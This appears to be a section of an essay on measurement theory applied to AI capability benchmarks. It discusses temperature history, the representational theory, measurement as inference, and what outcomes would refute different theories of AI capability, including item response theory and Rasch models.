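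Temperature raises a deeper difficulty. The physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different thermometer fluids don't expand in proportion to one another. To find out which fluid expands evenly, we would need a thermometer we already knew to be even. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists escaped this circle by repeated correction. They began with a rough ordering of things from hot to cold and built instruments that agreed with it. They then used the instruments to correct the ordering and develop theories, which led to better instruments.

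Scientists sometimes used theory to correct their measurements. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. Thomas Kuhn argued that chemists improved their techniques only by assuming the law.

The philosopher Eran Tal has called it a myth that scientists must find structure in non-numerical data before they assign numbers. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, agrees that this is a myth about physics but denies that the representational theory depends on it. In a model that Johann Pfanzagl published, people assign numbers directly to sounds. If the numbers satisfy certain conditions, researchers can derive comparisons between loudness intervals from them. Similarly, a cancellation test on AI models starts with success rates and checks whether their order is additive.

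Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, replies that the theory is about what can be measured and on which scales, and generally not about how to measure it. His best example is a theorem by Theodore Alper and Louis Narens about attributes that vary continuously. Under two symmetry conditions, it allows only ratio scales, interval scales and a type in between, whose unit can change only by certain factors, such as doubling or halving. No known measurement procedure produces this third type. The theory's founders had claimed more, since *Foundations of Measurement* equates the way a proof constructs the numbers with the measurement procedure.

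Baccelli's narrower claim is enough to make the axioms relevant to AI, because someone who says capability has doubled is claiming that capability has a certain structure, however they arrived at the number. But the history of temperature weakens the demand that evaluators first observe, without using any scores, which systems are more capable. They can begin with scores as long as they go on to correct them.

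### A stock of possible structures

*A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement* (Heilmann, 2015) avoids much of this dispute by treating the theory as a library of theorems and not as an account of measurement. Each theorem states which relations among objects, including imaginary or idealised ones, would allow numbers of a certain kind to represent them. Researchers can also work backwards from numbers already in use to the relations that would justify them. For example, economists used discount rates, which give future benefits less weight than present ones, long before Tjalling Koopmans supplied axioms for them in 1960.

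AI indices are well suited to this approach. An evaluator who says that model B is halfway between models A and C could check this using the theorem on conjoint measurement. If A with four attempts does as well as B with one, and B with four attempts does as well as C with one, then the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, provided that the axioms hold for models and budgets.

This reading answers two of the objections. If finding a representation no longer counts as measuring something, it doesn't matter that representations are easy to find, and if the relations can be hypothetical, they needn't come before theory. But it also means that a theorem in a library can't show that anyone has measured capability. Heilmann's approach has a second step, checking whether the required relations actually hold, which makes the axioms claims to test again.

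Rizza objects that Heilmann separates the theorems from the experiments that prompted them. For example, when listeners pick a sound midway in loudness between two others, their answer depends on which of the two they heard first. Theorists therefore shouldn't assume that the order makes no difference.

The available structures also go beyond Stevens's types. Philippi, whom Rizza discusses, describes researchers who rescale scores only with increasing functions that never get steeper. This allows more transformations than an interval scale but fewer than an ordinal scale. If an AI index scores 10, 20 and 25 at equally spaced dates, progress slows under every permitted function. Scores of 10, 15 and 25 wouldn't establish that progress had sped up, because some permitted functions make the second gain smaller than the first.

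### Measurement as inference

Many philosophers now describe measurement as inference within a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these accounts separate an instrument's *indication*, such as the position of a pointer, from the *outcome*, such as the claim that an object weighs 20 grams, give or take 1. To infer the outcome from the indication, scientists need a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings produce the reading. Outcomes have to fit what scientists know about the attribute and agree across different instruments, but they needn't match any relation that people could observe beforehand.

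AI benchmarks don't always agree in this way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Some benchmarks ranked the models more like benchmarks for a different concept than like benchmarks for the same concept. In some cases, sharing a format increased agreement more than sharing a concept did. Replacing the axioms with inference therefore doesn't make such scores easier to justify.

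Perrier applies the distinction, treating a raw benchmark score as an indication and the capability as the outcome. He has doubts about purely axiomatic methods but keeps the representational theory as one of three foundations, alongside measure theory (the mathematics behind probability) and the methods of physical and psychological measurement.

Jo and Wilson argue that every benchmark score already depends on a theory of capability, because even a plain average treats all questions as equally informative. They describe five theories that an evaluator could choose:

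- Capability is the average score.
- Capability is an underlying ability, as in item response theory.
- Capability is a set of separate skills. Solving 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction.
- Capability is a network of skills in which some depend on others.
- Capability also includes speed, which for an AI model could mean how much computation it spends.

They fitted the first four theories to results from seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of the prompts. The average and the item response model ranked the AI models mostly the same way, though the item response model separated some that the average couldn't. The two theories of skills also mostly agreed, but the network gave much higher scores for social reasoning. Without the network, a model that recommended films badly had to be weak in social reasoning, whereas the network allowed that it might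 lack knowledge of the world instead. The choice of theory therefore mattered more for claims about particular skills than for the overall ranking.

Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is correct. They ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card that states what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured and which sources of variation the analysis includes. They also ask evaluators to check, where possible, whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

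Some developers would object that benchmarks are only quick engineering guides. Jo and Wilson accept that use but reply that it still relies on assumptions about which differences matter, and that stating them helps when other people reuse the scores. Other developers care only whether scores predict real-world results. Jo and Wilson reply that an explicit theory clarifies what a score predicts.

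### What each theory rules out

An evaluator who adopts one of these theories needs to know which results would count against it. The axioms help by turning a formula into predictions about order, which the evaluator can check without first estimating abilities. Vessonen also argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches help make numbers interpretable in different ways.

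| Theory of capability | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Average score | none, because any results have an average |
| Separate skills, each either mastered or not, all of which an item requires | three AI models with three different success rates on one item |
| Item response theory with one ability | one AI model leads another on one item and trails it on a different item |
| Rasch model | the same, or two items whose order of difficulty differs between AI models, or a violation of double cancellation |

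These predictions concern true success rates, so the evaluator has to allow for the effects of chance and wording on observed scores. Suppose models A, B and C solve an item 20, 55 and 90 per cent of the time. A single ability can explain this, but all-or-nothing skills can't, because they allow only two success rates on an item, one for models that have every skill it needs and one for all other models. Now suppose A leads B by 80 to 60 per cent on one item and trails by 30 to 50 on another. Separate skills can explain this, since each model may have a skill that the other lacks, but a single ability can't.

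Jo and Wilson treated skills as matters of degree, so their version of the theory no longer predicts two fixed rates. If each item had its own graded skill, the theory could fit any results. Their version can be refuted only because they decided in advance which skills each task needs.

Epoch AI's index uses item response theory with one ability and treats whole benchmarks as the items, so it predicts that one of any two AI models will do at least as well as the other on every benchmark. If GPT-6 Astra's lead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering are both real, that prediction is wrong for these two models, even if the index predicts most other scores well.
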